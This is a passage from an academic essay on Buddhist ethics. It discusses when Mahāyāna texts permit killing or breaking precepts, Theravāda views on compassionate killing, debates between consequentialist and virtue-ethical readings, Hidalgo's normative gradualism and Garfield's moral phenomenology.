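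The doctrine of no-self weakens one familiar objection to adding up benefits and harms across people. A patient can reasonably accept a painful operation because she will enjoy the benefit later. Critics of utilitarianism say that making one person suffer for another's benefit is unfair, because nothing compensates the one who suffers. Parfit thought that such objections are much weaker if the boundaries between persons are not deep. But a reductionist about persons could also draw the opposite conclusion. If the patient today and the patient next year are one person only by convention, perhaps the later benefit does not fully compensate today's patient either, and we should be more hesitant to trade present pain for later benefit within a life.

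So the argument undermines egoists who justify their selfishness by appealing to an enduring self. It somewhat weakens the case of those who appeal to continuity or to the shape of a whole life, but does not refute them. The case for calling Śāntideva a maximiser has to rest on other passages, such as the one where he requires a bodhisattva to cause small pains to prevent great ones.

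## When do Mahāyāna texts permit killing or breaking a precept?

In the best-known Buddhist story about breaking a precept for a better outcome, a ship's captain kills a robber. The story comes from the *Skill-in-Means Sūtra*, an early Mahāyāna scripture in which the Buddha tells it about one of his past lives. Jenkins (2011), in *On the auspiciousness of compassionate violence*, shows that Asaṅga, Śāntideva and several other major Indian authors relied on it when discussing whether a bodhisattva may kill.

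### The captain's choice

In *On the Paramita of Ingenuity*, an English version of the sūtra that Garma Chang published in 1983, five hundred merchants are waiting for a wind to take them home with their treasure. A robber disguised as a trader has joined them, and he plans to kill them all and keep the treasure. In a dream, a sea god warns the captain, Great Compassion. The god explains that the merchants are all bodhisattvas, so for killing them the robber would stay in hell for as long as it takes them to complete the path to Buddhahood. The god asks the captain to find a way to save both the merchants and the robber.

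The captain thinks about this for seven days and tells nobody. His options come down to three:

| The captain | The robber | The merchants | The captain's own fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| does nothing | murders them and goes to hell for aeons | die | probably dies too, since the robber means to go home alone |
| warns the merchants | dies at their hands | survive, but have bad rebirths because they killed out of hatred | has killed nobody |
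| kills the robber | dies, and is reborn in a heaven | get home without having killed anyone | expects aeons in hell, but escapes a hundred thousand aeons of rebirth |

He chooses the third and kills the robber with a spear.

The choice looks easy partly because the captain never considers tying the robber up. He assumes that the merchants would kill the man if they knew, which is surprising because the merchants are bodhisattvas, although Jenkins notes that early Mahāyāna authors often describe bodhisattvas making serious mistakes. It is also unclear why the robber goes to a heaven, since he had robbed people for years without remorse and dying before he could commit another crime would not cancel the karma of the earlier ones. The author seems to have wanted the story to end well for everyone.

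### Asaṅga's list

Asaṅga discusses a similar case in his handbook for bodhisattvas, alongside other precepts that a bodhisattva may break out of compassion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives these examples:

- He may lie to save someone from death or serious harm.
- He may criticise a person's bad friends to him, which is normally forbidden as divisive speech, to stop them corrupting him.
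- He may overthrow a wicked king or remove a corrupt temple administrator.
- He may steal back what a thief took from a monastic community, which spares the thief the bad karma of using it.
- He may kill a bandit who is about to murder many spiritually advanced beings.

Asaṅga sets strict conditions for the killing. The bandit's intended victims include arahants and others of the highest moral standing, and killing such people leads straight to hell in the next life. The bodhisattva must be willing to go to hell himself to keep the bandit from going there. He must act with regret and from empathy alone. A later commentator, Jinaputra, adds that he must have no other way to stop the bandit. Asaṅga writes that a bodhisattva who meets his conditions is blameless and "produces abundant merit". Jenkins counts nine uses of this formula in Asaṅga's discussion of permitted violations.

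Asaṅga also requires a wholesome or neutral state of mind. Most commentators think he means the bodhisattva's, but Lambert Schmithausen thinks he means the bandit's. That reading would also make sense, because Buddhists believe that a person's last thought strongly affects the next rebirth. If the bandit died in a murderous rage, he might be reborn in the hell the bodhisattva was trying to save him from.

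It is also unclear whether a bodhisattva ever has to kill. Asaṅga says that a bodhisattva is at fault if he sees that harsh treatment would benefit others but avoids it to spare them unhappiness. But the Tibetan philosopher Tsongkhapa observed that the Indian commentaries on this chapter sometimes permit killing without calling it a fault to refrain. A consequentialist who thought that killing the bandit would have the best outcome would normally call it a duty. A mere permission is closer to one of Kagan's options, although this bodhisattva is hardly pursuing a project of his own, since he expects to suffer for the killing.

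Śāntideva's permission in the *Guide* is broader, since he requires only compassion and a foreseen benefit and mentions no emergency. In the *Training Anthology* he quotes a scripture that permits killing someone who is about to commit one of the crimes that lead straight to hell. He also retells the *Skill-in-Means Sūtra*'s story of Jyotis, a young brahmin who had vowed to be celibate. A woman threatened to kill herself unless he slept with her, and he broke his vow to save her life.

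### Candrakīrti's hunter and the meaning of harm

The seventh-century philosopher Candrakīrti uses the captain's story too, but adds more ordinary examples. In one, a hunter's two sons are quarrelling at the edge of a cliff, and one grabs the other, meaning to throw them both over. The hunter cannot reach them in time, so he shoots one son with an arrow and saves the other. In another, a doctor cuts off a snake-bitten finger to stop the poison spreading.

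These examples seem to contradict Candrakīrti's own criticism of violence. He wrote that a superior sage "does not regard violence as virtuous behavior", and he condemned kings who defended their wars. Jenkins argues that the conflict comes largely from translation. The Sanskrit word *hiṃsā* is closer to "harm" than to "violence", and its opposite, *ahiṃsā*, means doing no harm. The doctor causes pain by cutting off the finger, but he does no harm. The same applies to the hunter, because the son he shot would otherwise have died in the fall. Some Tibetan scholars told Jenkins that a bodhisattva who kills out of compassion is not being violent at all.

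This explains how Candrakīrti could condemn *hiṃsā* and still excuse the hunter. It also makes *ahiṃsā* much less informative, because people can apply it only after deciding which acts are harmful. Jenkins points out that Indian authors who praised *ahiṃsā* could also approve of war, torture and animal sacrifice, because they thought these were justified and beneficial.

### Merit or hell?

Scholars disagree about what happens to someone who kills out of compassion. Harvey thinks the captain did something evil, though necessary, and suffered for it. He cites the thorn that later pierced the Buddha's foot, which the Buddha described as the result of having once killed a man with a spear. Keown argues that because the captain accepts that he will go to hell, the killing must still be immoral.

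The sūtra supports Jenkins, who thinks the captain earned merit. The Buddha explains that nothing can injure his body and that he himself made the thorn appear. Twenty men in the audience were each planning to murder an enemy, and when they heard that even a Buddha suffers for having killed, they confessed and gave up their plans. Keown's argument relies on what the captain expected, but the Buddha says the captain in fact escaped a hundred thousand aeons of rebirth.

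Jenkins suspects that an old mistranslation has misled people here. In the standard English version of the *Training Anthology*, Jyotis says that sleeping with the woman set him back by ten thousand ages. A later translator, Mark Tatz, found that the passage actually says Jyotis's compassion shortened his time in the cycle of rebirth.

There are two possible exceptions. The sixth-century philosopher Bhāviveka wrote that some reformed murderers touched hell only as a silk ball touches the ground before bouncing up again. He then discussed bodhisattvas who kill out of compassion, and many Tibetan scholars believe that these bodhisattvas also go to hell very briefly. In another scripture, a brahmin travelling with five hundred merchants meets a friend who is the scout for five hundred bandits. He kills the scout so that the bandits will not find the caravan, without telling the merchants, who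 would have killed the scout themselves. This prevents 999 people from becoming murderers. Jenkins could not establish whether the brahmin went to hell, and admits that if the brahmin did, it would count strongly against his view.

Teng (2023), in *Is Killing with Good-will a Necessary Evil?*, suggests that scholars expect too much consistency here. In Teng's view, Buddhists can regard well-meant killing as bad karma without opposing it in every case. Many Buddhists may believe this, but it doesn't fit Asaṅga's claim that the killer is blameless.

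If Jenkins is right, killing the robber was a wholesome act, not a wrong that the captain committed reluctantly. We still wouldn't know whether it was wholesome because of its results or because of the compassion behind it.

### What the cases prove

The captain's story is good evidence that the First Precept, against killing, has exceptions, at least in Mahāyāna ethics. It also shows that a bodhisattva may kill someone for that person's own good without asking first, which many Western deontologists would reject.

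But the story doesn't show that a bodhisattva may sacrifice one being for others. Keown thinks it reflects a consequentialist weighing of goods against evils, with the captain's compassion and five hundred lives on one side and the robber's death on the other. But the robber also benefits from being killed, because he goes to a heaven instead of hell. Someone who refused to add up benefits across people could still approve of the killing, since it leaves everyone better off.

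The hunter's case doesn't settle the question either, because the son he shot would have fallen to his death moments later. Candrakīrti also mentions a caravan leader who shoots a lion to protect his companions. This comes closer to sacrificing one being for others, since the lion would otherwise have lived. But the lion was attacking, and a Buddhist could add that its death kept it from killing people.

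A later episode in the *Skill-in-Means Sūtra* is a better example for Goodman. Religious rivals of the Buddha murder a woman called Sundarī and bury her near his monastery. The Buddha knows about the plan and could stop them, but he lets the murder happen. The killers are disgraced and have bad rebirths, and eighty-four thousand people gain insight after hearing him teach. The Buddha says that Sundarī's life was about to end anyway, and that her karma made a violent death certain. Nothing similar offsets the harm to her killers, whom he allows to ruin themselves so that many others can benefit.

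Even so, the Buddha doesn't kill anyone. Harris asked whether a bodhisattva should badly damage one being's spiritual progress to help countless others. Sundarī's story suggests that a Buddha may allow such damage, but someone could accept that and still think that causing the damage is wrong.

### The captain without rebirth

If death is the end, the robber loses the rest of his life and gains nothing in return. A utilitarian who judges single acts would still tell the captain to kill him if nothing gentler would work, because five hundred deaths are worse than one. But she might want him to warn the merchants first, since they would no longer risk hell by getting angry and could help him overpower the robber. Goodman's character consequentialist would also have to count the damage to the merchants' characters if they killed out of hatred.

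Without hell, it is much harder to justify killing the robber out of compassion for him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains Asaṅga's view by comparing the robber to a brother who has been drugged and attacks you with a knife. Taking the knife away would save your brother from a lifetime of regret, which is a good reason to disarm him but not to kill him. A virtue ethicist might say that becoming a mass murderer would be a disaster for the robber even without hell. But a living murderer can reform, as Aṅgulimāla, a notorious killer in the early discourses, did when he met the Buddha. So the captain would have to act mainly out of compassion for the merchants, and one of Asaṅga's main reasons for permitting the killing would be gone.

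A deontologist who thought the First Precept had no exceptions would forbid the killing whether or not rebirth occurs. But many deontologists permit killing an attacker to defend his victims. They and most virtue ethicists could agree with the utilitarian about the captain.

The theories disagree more clearly if we replace the robber with a harmless passenger whose death would save everyone else on board. A utilitarian would have to approve of killing him too, unless the wider effects were bad enough. Most deontologists and most Aristotelians would refuse. Asaṅga's permission doesn't cover this case even if there is rebirth, because the passenger is not about to commit a crime that would send him to hell.

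### Could anyone kill out of compassion?

Theravāda commentators would not have believed the captain's story. *Can Killing a Living Being Ever Be an Act of Compassion?* (Gethin 2004) explains that they thought compassion and the intention to kill could not exist in the mind at the same time. They listed five components of killing: a living being, the awareness that it is alive, the thought of killing it, the action, and the being's death. They held that the thought of killing always comes from hatred and delusion and is always accompanied by an unpleasant feeling. Even when a king smiles as he orders a thief's execution, they said, the decision itself is unpleasant.

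This explains why the scriptures say an arahant cannot intentionally kill. He has no hatred or delusion left, so he cannot form the intention. Gethin's *Buddhist monks, Buddhist kings, Buddhist violence* (2007) also cites early discourses in which the Buddha tells professional soldiers that those who die fighting go to hell, not to a heaven as the soldiers had heard.

The commentators accepted some acts that hurt people. In an early discourse, the Buddha asks a prince what he would do if the baby on his lap put a pebble in its mouth. The prince says he would take it out even if he drew blood, because he has compassion for the child. The Buddha says he sometimes speaks harshly for the same reason. Candrakīrti's example of the doctor is similar to this one, but his example of the hunter is not.

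Keown (2016), in *On Compassionate Killing and the Abhidhamma's "Psychological Ethics"*, disputes the commentators' claim that intentional killing always involves aversion, since a case in the monastic code seems to involve killing from compassion. The claim is also hard to test. If a vet says she put down a dying dog out of pity, the commentators can always answer that she felt some aversion she did not notice. Gethin gives a more practical reason to take the claim seriously. People who kill to end suffering may really be trying to get rid of something they cannot bear to see, and a friendly attitude towards the sufferer might do more good.

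The two traditions reach different verdicts, but their reasoning is similar. Asaṅga also judges the killing by the killer's state of mind, if most commentators have understood him correctly, and he uses the same categories of wholesome, unwholesome and neutral. The disagreement is largely about psychology, because he thinks a person can kill in a wholesome state. This supports the view that motives make acts right or wrong, since a Theravāda commentator could reject the captain's story without mentioning its results.

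A consequentialist can still explain the Theravāda position as advice about character, as Siderits might. People who cannot bring themselves to kill will never start a massacre, though they will sometimes fail to prevent one. The consequentialist would have to show that the world is better with such people in it, which is not how the commentators argued for their view.

### Who may break a precept?

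The Buddha ends his explanation in the *Skill-in-Means Sūtra* by telling his listener to keep it secret from ordinary people, who would not understand it. The would-be murderers in the audience hear only that killers suffer for what they do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Asaṅga and Śāntideva likewise allow only advanced practitioners who act from compassion to break the rules.

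A consequentialist and a virtue ethicist can both accept this restriction, for different reasons. The consequentialist would say that most people are bad at judging when a killing would do good, whereas a god told the captain what the robber was planning, who the merchants were and how long the robber would spend in hell. The virtue ethicist would say that most people could not do what the captain did, because they would kill in anger or fear. If an ordinary, angry man received the same reliable information, the consequentialist might let him act, but the virtue ethicist would still hesitate.

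Mahāyāna authors did not always keep to the restriction. In the scripture *Range of the Bodhisattva*, a king learns that he may fight a defensive war and earn great merit if he acts with compassion and avoids needless destruction. Jenkins finds no suggestion that the king has to be a bodhisattva. The *Mahāparinirvāṇa Sūtra* permits someone with a pure motive to kill those who persecute Buddhists. A ruler could easily abuse this permission, since he would be judging his own motives.

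Theravāda Buddhists also found ways to excuse killing. In the *Mahāvaṃsa*, a Sri Lankan chronicle, King Duṭṭhagāmaṇi is troubled after killing vast numbers of enemies in battle. Eight arahants reassure him that only one and a half of the dead counted as people. One had taken the precepts, and another, who counted as half, had only declared himself a Buddhist. They say the rest were no more than animals.

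Keown asks whether readers should copy the bodhisattvas who break precepts or "simply admire" them. Jenkins at first favours admiration, describing compassionate killing as supererogatory (beyond anyone's duty) and not an ethic of imitation. But he then points out that Candrakīrti's examples are about doctors, parents and caravan leaders, and that they persuade us because we would do the same. The second point seems right for the doctor and the hunter, who can see the danger without special knowledge of karma.

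The captain's example is much harder to follow, partly because gods warned him and people rarely get such warnings. He was also willing to go to hell for the robber's sake, and Jenkins argues that this willingness kept him out of hell. Someone who knows how the story ends and kills expecting merit is not making the same sacrifice.

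## Do Theravāda and Mahāyāna ethics belong to different theory families?

Theravāda commentators thought nobody could kill out of compassion, while Asaṅga thought a bodhisattva could do so and earn merit. Some scholars explain disagreements like this by giving each tradition its own moral theory. Keown applied his Aristotelian reading mainly to the Theravāda and, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, interpreted the Mahāyāna as involving a kind of consequentialism. Goodman finds consequentialism in both traditions, but thinks Theravāda Buddhists apply it to rules and later Mahāyāna Buddhists came to apply it to individual acts. Fink thinks a single form of virtue ethics covers both traditions.

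### Rules and acts

In Goodman's view, as Keown summarises it, Theravāda Buddhists keep the five precepts because they believe this has the best consequences overall, while Mahāyāna authors moved towards act consequentialism when they let bodhisattvas break a precept to do more good. The claim about Theravāda began as a concession by Keown himself. Davis points out in *The Scope for Wisdom* that in 1992 Keown considered a theory in which people follow the precepts inflexibly because doing so reduces suffering. Keown called it the "closest approximation" to Buddhist ethics that consequentialism could offer, but rejected it.

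The advice to Rāhula fits rule consequentialism better than act consequentialism. The Buddha gives it just after telling him never to lie, even as a joke. An act consequentialist would allow a lie that did enough good, but a rule consequentialist might not. In the monastic code, the Buddha's reasons for making rules also include results such as the good of the community, the faith of the public and the survival of his teaching.

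Davis replies that a compassionate founder would make such rules anyway, so compassion could be the deeper explanation. The monastic code is also weak evidence about the precepts. Eating after noon is wrong only for people who have undertaken not to do it, and it makes sense to justify a rule like that by its benefits to the community. But when Theravāda commentators explain why killing is wrong, they point to the hatred in the killer's mind.

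Davis thinks both early Buddhists and modern Theravāda teachers evaluate passing states of mind first, and actions only afterwards. He complains that neither Keown nor Goodman clearly distinguishes these two groups, which are separated by more than two thousand years. Davis accepts that a consequentialism about states of mind, which he calls "Quality-Consequentialism", would reach many of the same conclusions as the early discourses, but he thinks it gets their foundation wrong.

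The other half of Goodman's view doesn't cleanly separate Theravāda from Mahāyāna ethics either. Goodman counts Asaṅga as a rule consequentialist, so the shift from rule to act consequentialism would have happened within the Mahāyāna, in the centuries between Asaṅga and Śāntideva.

### Is the arahant selfish?

The two traditions seem further apart in their final aims, since an arahant seeks his own release and a bodhisattva everyone's. Mahāyāna authors who accused arahants of selfishness called the older path *Hīnayāna*. Anālayo, in *The Hīnayāna Fallacy*, describes how Japanese delegates promoted the term in the West at the 1893 World's Parliament of Religions in Chicago, and concludes that it is misleading as a name for any Buddhist school. The term is also ruder than its usual English translation, "small vehicle", suggests. *Hīna* means "inferior" or "deficient", as Anālayo explains in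 *There Is No Hinayana* (2021), and "small" was a euphemism that Chinese translators used.

The early discourses contain much evidence against the accusation. *Arahants, Bodhisattvas, and Buddhas*, an essay by the American monk Bhikkhu Bodhi on Access to Insight, cites several in which the Buddha sorts people by whether they pursue their own good, others' good, both or neither. He praises those who pursue both, for instance by keeping the five precepts and encouraging others to keep them. He also sent his first disciples out to teach "out of compassion for the world".

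The discourse on loving-kindness is also one of the most frequently recited scriptures in Southeast Asia. A meditator wishes happiness for herself, people she loves, strangers and people she dislikes, until the wish extends to all beings. Someone who does this every day can hardly be indifferent to others. But we can't infer her final aim from the practice, because the Buddha also recommended loving-kindness as a way to free one's own mind from hatred.

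Bodhi admits a real difference. In the early discourses the Buddha never urges anyone to become a Buddha, and no disciple asks him how. Bodhi finds this puzzling, since Buddhists of every school later agreed that the Buddha had prepared for his own role over many lives.

Samuels's *The Bodhisattva Ideal in Theravāda Theory and Practice* shows that later Theravāda Buddhists took up the bodhisattva's aim. In the *Buddhavaṃsa*, one of the later books of the Pali canon, an ascetic called Sumedha lies down in the mud so that a Buddha of a distant age can walk over him. He realises he could reach liberation that day but decides to become a Buddha instead. A twelfth-century Sri Lankan monk ended a commentary with the wish "May I become a Buddha". Around 1900, another monk, Doratiyāveye, refused to practise some secret meditation techniques because he thought they would make him an arahant within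 seven lives at most.

Samuels objects that Mahāyāna authors such as Asaṅga and Candrakīrti compared an ideal with an institution, when they should have compared the arahant's path with the bodhisattva's, or one school with another. This is a good objection to any neat division of moral theories between the two traditions, since a Theravāda monk who has vowed to become a Buddha has the same final aim as Śāntideva. But only a small minority of Theravāda Buddhists aim to become Buddhas, so Keown's contrast may still describe what most people in each tradition are trying to achieve.

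### Three levels of discipline

Keown describes a scheme of three levels in which Mahāyāna authors included the older ethics. On the first level, a practitioner observes the basic precepts. On the second, she cultivates the virtues and other good qualities she needs for nirvana. On the third, she acts to benefit others. Mahāyāna authors claimed that the early disciples had not got much beyond the first level. This claim is hard to believe, because disciples who only kept precepts would have ignored most of the eightfold path.

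The scheme's three levels describe what a bodhisattva does but not why it is right, so they need not be deontology, virtue ethics and consequentialism stacked on top of one another. A consequentialist can say that the first two levels prepare the bodhisattva to help others, while a virtue ethicist can say that helping others is how a generous and wise person behaves. Asaṅga's permission to break precepts suggests that the third level outranks the first. To choose between consequentialism and virtue ethics, we would need to know whether it also outranks the second.

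Goodman cites a story from the *Avataṃsaka Sūtra* that seems to show this. A young seeker, Sudhana, visits King Anala and is shocked to find demons punishing criminals at his court. The king explains that he created both the demons and the criminals by magic to frighten his subjects into behaving well. Goodman argues that the king is willing to damage his own honesty for a much greater gain in other people's virtue.

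Fink answers that whether the king has compromised his honesty depends on what honesty is. He has if an honest person never deceives anyone, but not if an honest person may deceive someone for a compelling moral reason. Fink thinks Theravāda Buddhists held the stricter conception, so on his account the traditions could share a virtue ethics and disagree about what one of the virtues requires. But this answer works too easily, because if honesty allows a lie whenever it would do enough good, the good results seem to explain what counts as honest.

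### Hidalgo's normative gradualism

In *Buddhist Ethics as a Path*, Hidalgo suggests that both main readings are correct, but about people at different stages of the path. On this view, which he calls "normative gradualism", what a person has reason to do depends on how far along she is.

The view relies on a distinction between objective and subjective reasons, which Hidalgo explains with an example from the British philosopher Bernard Williams. Sam wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass in front of him contains one, but it contains petrol. Sam has no objective reason to drink it, because the facts count against it. But he has a subjective reason, since he would have an objective reason if his belief were true.

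Hidalgo thinks most people are in Sam's position when they put themselves first:

1. A person has an objective reason for special concern about herself if, and only if, she has an enduring self.
2. Nobody has an enduring self, so nobody has this objective reason.
3. Most people believe that they have one, so they have a subjective reason for special concern about themselves.
4. The objective reasons that remain are reasons to reduce suffering wherever it occurs.

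He takes the fourth step from Śāntideva's argument about ownerless suffering. He adds that a subjective reason weakens as the belief behind it does. If Sam is 99 percent sure that the glass contains gin and tonic, he has a stronger reason to drink than if he is 51 percent sure. Belief in the self also comes in degrees, so the reasons that depend on it can weaken too.

Arguments alone won't make them fade. Hidalgo cites the philosopher Miri Albahari, who observes that people can accept the case against the self and still feel that they have one. Buddhist practice is supposed to change that feeling. A meditator watches thoughts come and go without treating them as hers. Anger reinforces the sense of a "me" whom someone has wronged, so replacing it with loving-kindness weakens that sense. Keeping the precept against stealing restrains greed, which depends on the idea of an "I" who would be better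 off with the stolen goods.

Suppose a woman takes up meditation because she is anxious. At first her reasons are much as Keown describes. She wants to suffer less and live better, and has reason to cultivate patience and kindness for her own sake. As her belief in the self weakens, her reasons for favouring herself weaken and those for helping others grow stronger. If she loses the belief completely, only impartial reasons are left, as on Goodman's reading.

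This would explain why scholars find good evidence for both theories. Buddhist authors wrote for people at different stages, so a reader who concentrates on advice to beginners will get a different impression from one who concentrates on advanced bodhisattvas. The explanation fits Śāntideva's suggestion that people start by giving away vegetables and may eventually be able to give their own flesh. It also fits Winston King's observations in Burma, which led him to conclude in 1964 that Theravāda Buddhists had two moralities, one for ordinary people who wanted merit and a good rebirth, and another for advanced practitioners, mainly monks, who wanted the wisdom that ends rebirth.

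### Problems with gradualism

Hidalgo's view favours consequentialism more than it first appears to. On his account, consequentialism describes people's objective reasons, while virtue ethics describes the reasons they seem to have while under an illusion. Keown could not accept this, because he thinks virtue is part of the goal. Hidalgo says his argument would still hold if the objective reasons turned out to be those of virtue ethics or particularism. Its structure would hold, but it would no longer explain why the consequentialist reading has so much support.

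The view also has doubtful implications for people who have finished the path. Hidalgo agrees that an arahant would refuse to kill in any circumstances. But an arahant no longer believes in a self, so on the main version of Hidalgo's theory he should have only reasons to reduce suffering, and these would sometimes favour killing. Soon after his awakening, the Buddha was inclined to live at ease and not teach, because teaching would be wearisome. He did teach in the end, but this inclination would be odd in someone whose only remaining reasons were impartial.

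Another difficulty is that the early discourses, which provide the best evidence for the virtue-ethical reading, may not deny the self. Davis argues that the Buddha neither asserts nor denies there that a self exists, and in one discourse the Buddha calls both opinions "a thicket of views". If Davis is right, Hidalgo's second step comes from later Buddhist philosophy. Hidalgo also needs his first step, which he defends by saying that discovering no-self would not be liberating if people could have some other reason for special self-concern. But the discovery might free someone from craving and fear and still leave her with a reason to look after her own future.

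Reasons for loyalty would fade along with reasons for self-concern. Hidalgo accepts that special duties to friends and family, and the duty to keep promises, depend on believing in persons. In a story that Theravāda kings took as a model, the Buddha, in an earlier life as Vessantara, gives away his children. Most parents would object that the children have a claim on him. Hidalgo has to say that this claim loses its force as Vessantara makes progress.

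Hidalgo doesn't say who judges what stage a person has reached, and strictly speaking his theory doesn't need a judge, because a person's subjective reasons depend on her own beliefs. But she needs to know her stage to use the theory to make decisions. She could easily be wrong, since belief in the self can survive in someone who sincerely rejects it. People also have motives to exaggerate their progress. King Mahinda IV of Sri Lanka, who called himself a bodhisattva, proclaimed that only bodhisattvas would become kings of the island. A cautious practitioner might keep the beginner's rules however advanced she felt, but then gradualism would make little difference to what she did.

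### What is missing from East Asia

Nearly all of this evidence comes from Indian and Tibetan texts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article explicitly leaves out East Asian Mahāyāna, and Keown's textbook concentrates on the Theravāda. "Mahāyāna ethics" therefore often means the ethics of a few Indian authors, mainly Asaṅga and Śāntideva.

Zen shows how much this omission could matter. Zen teachers often speak of going beyond right and wrong. Dōgen told his monks that good and evil arise according to circumstances. He also told them to follow the monastic regulations, but asked which precept a person fails to observe while sitting in meditation. Maraldo argues in *The Alternative Normativity of Zen* that such remarks still contain an "ought", because they call on people to practise and to awaken.

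Maraldo sees the Zen precepts, which people accept as vows, as a distinctive kind of rule. Unlike an ordinary promise to do something later, the vow not to kill binds the practitioner at each moment, so "I will abstain from taking life" becomes "I am abstaining". She keeps the vow through an ongoing practice that she values for its own sake. This account is close to the constitutive view of the path that Finnigan found in Dōgen. It leaves less room for gradualism, because if people actualise enlightenment whenever they practise, there is no long series of stages over which their reasons could change.

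East Asian sources might also complicate the claim that Mahāyāna ethics is agent-neutral. Zen institutions adapted Confucian moral norms, while Confucians such as the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi took up quiet sitting. If East Asian Buddhists accepted Confucian family loyalty as part of the path, and not merely as local custom, their ethics, unlike Śāntideva's, would give different people different aims.

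## Is Buddhist ethics about how we perceive rather than how we choose?

Hidalgo reconciles Keown and Goodman by arguing that each is right about part of the Buddhist path. Jay Garfield, an American philosopher who works on Tibetan Buddhism, thinks both are wrong about where to start. His *Seeing Sentient Beings* (2017) argues that Śāntideva's main concern is how people experience the world, especially one another. On this view, good acts, motives and traits follow from experiencing the world well. Garfield calls this approach "moral phenomenology" (phenomenology is the study of what experience is like).

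An untrained person experiences herself as the centre of the world, and other people as helping her or getting in her way. Garfield (2011), in *What is it like to be a bodhisattva?*, traces this to a mostly unconscious fear of death. We know that we and everything we care about will end, but we live as though we didn't know it. We cling to whatever makes us feel safe and push away whatever reminds us that we are vulnerable. Someone who saw herself as impermanent and dependent on others would have less to defend. She would see another person's pain as something to relieve, much as she sees her own, without having to reason from a principle.

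A Buddhist practitioner must learn to see impermanence as well as believe in it. Śāntideva distinguishes two forms of *bodhicitta*, the resolve to become awakened for the benefit of all beings, and compares them to a person who wants to travel and one who has travelled. In Garfield's view, the first person knows what she is trying to see and the second sees it. Meditation turns the knowledge into perception, much as training lets a radiologist see a tumour where other people see a grey smudge.

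This reading explains why Śāntideva put a difficult chapter on metaphysics near the end of a practical poem. Lele also thinks the metaphysics matters to the ethics, but he treats it as a set of premises, whereas Garfield thinks it has to change what the reader sees. Garfield's claim about interdependence has weaker evidence. He concedes that no classical Indian author or Tibetan commentator explicitly says that virtue comes from appreciating one's connection to other beings, and he offers this part of his account as a reconstruction.

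### An insult at work

Suppose Ben tells a meeting that Anna's report is lazy. We might think that Anna first hears a neutral fact, then evaluates it, then decides what to do. Garfield argues that Buddhist psychologists rejected this picture because they thought perception already includes evaluation, feeling and a readiness to act. On their view, the episode goes roughly like this:

1. Anna hears the remark as an attack on her, and Ben looks like an enemy.
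2. She feels hurt, then angry.
3. She wants to humiliate him, and a reply about his missed deadlines is already forming.
4. She says it.

The easiest place to intervene is just before the last step. Śāntideva advises people who notice that they are angry, or that they want to belittle others, to "remain like a block of wood". Anna can do this without feeling any less angry, if she notices the anger in time.

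She can also work on the anger itself. Śāntideva observes that one person does harm out of delusion and another gets angry out of delusion, and asks which of them is guiltless. Buddhaghosa, in the *Path of Purification*, tells a resentful meditator to ask whether he is angry with the other man's hair, his nails or his skin. Someone who considers his enemy part by part like this finds nothing for his anger to settle on.

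Changing the first step takes much longer. After years of practice, Anna might hear Ben's words as a claim about a report, made by someone who is perhaps anxious about his own position. She could still tell him he is wrong, or realise he is right.

Until then, Garfield would compare her to someone looking at the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. We aren't to blame for how the lines look, but we are responsible for not relying on the appearance. This is sensible, but it means a beginner still has to choose. Anna stays silent because she decides not to trust her perception, so Garfield's account describes the end of the path better than the beginning.

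### Intention before decision

The Buddha identified karma with intention. Maria Heim, an American scholar of Pali Buddhism, thinks that whether this makes choice central depends on what "intention" means. In *The Forerunner Of All Things*, Heim (2013) examines how early Theravāda authors understood intention, and resists fitting them into Western theories. According to New Books Network's *Maria Heim, "The Forerunner of All Things"*, the moral psychology she finds in Buddhaghosa is very different from a modern ethics of individual choices and decisions.

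The Pali word is *cetanā*. In the Abhidhamma, it is present in every moment of consciousness, including moments when nobody is deciding anything. Buddhaghosa compares it to a head carpenter, who does his own work and makes sure the other carpenters do theirs. *Cetanā* likewise coordinates feeling, attention and the rest of the mind around an object. Anna's *cetanā* is therefore active as soon as she hears Ben, before she has considered what to say.

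This supports Garfield's claim that ethics begins before deliberation. But in the Abhidhamma perception and intention arise together, so it doesn't show that perception comes first. Monastic lawyers also needed a narrower idea of intention, much closer to a decision, to judge whether a monk had meant to kill.

Buddhaghosa's account of the four immeasurable attitudes is better evidence for Garfield's view. For each attitude, Buddhaghosa names a way of seeing that gives rise to it and a "near enemy" that people easily mistake for it.

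| Attitude | What the meditator sees | Near enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Loving-kindness | What is lovable in other beings | Attachment |
| Compassion | The helplessness of those overwhelmed by suffering | Grief |
| Joy | Other beings' success | Worldly excitement |
| Equanimity | That all beings are the owners of their deeds | Ignorant indifference |

Two people might visit a sick friend every day, one out of love and the other out of attachment. Their conduct could look the same to an observer, but Buddhaghosa would say they see the friend differently.

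Buddhaghosa and Garfield disagree about equanimity. Garfield takes it to be freedom from egocentricity and thinks it makes the other three attitudes possible. Buddhaghosa's meditators develop it last, after reaching deep concentration through the other three. This does not refute Garfield, who is interpreting Śāntideva, but Buddhists evidently had more than one view about which way of seeing comes first.

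### Virtue ethics under another name?

In his review of Garfield's earlier book *Engaging Buddhism*, Goodman says that Garfield's account "could easily be classified as a form of virtue ethics". Virtue ethicists have long recognised that character affects what people notice. A generous woman sees her neighbour's empty fridge as a reason to bring food, while a mean one may not notice it.

Garfield replies that virtue ethicists emphasise action and neglect perception, which is unfair to many of them. He also says that they make morality serve the agent's own flourishing, whereas Śāntideva wants to benefit everyone. This second reply is a reasonable objection to comparing Śāntideva with Aristotle, but a virtue ethics can be universal in scope. Harris doubted in 2015 that anyone could classify Śāntideva, but he defends such a reading in *Buddhist Ethics and the Bodhisattva Path*. There he combines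 virtue and universal concern with the claim that moral cultivation is central to a person's own happiness.

Garfield's view still differs from virtue ethics in how it explains why a way of seeing is good. A virtue ethicist can say that it is good because a good person sees that way. Garfield says that it is good because it is accurate, and that people become good by seeing accurately.

Garfield mentions a Tibetan meditation that is a hard case for this view. Meditators strengthen their compassion by picturing every being as their mother. If rebirth has no beginning, every being probably has been their mother. But according to Richard Hayes's (2022) review of Garfield's later book, *Buddhist Ethics*, Garfield argues that karma does not depend on rebirth. Without rebirth, the meditators become kinder by imagining something false. Garfield could call the exercise a temporary aid to seeing the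 truth that other beings matter as much as oneself. Someone who thinks the kindness would be just as good if it never led to that insight is not really a moral phenomenologist.

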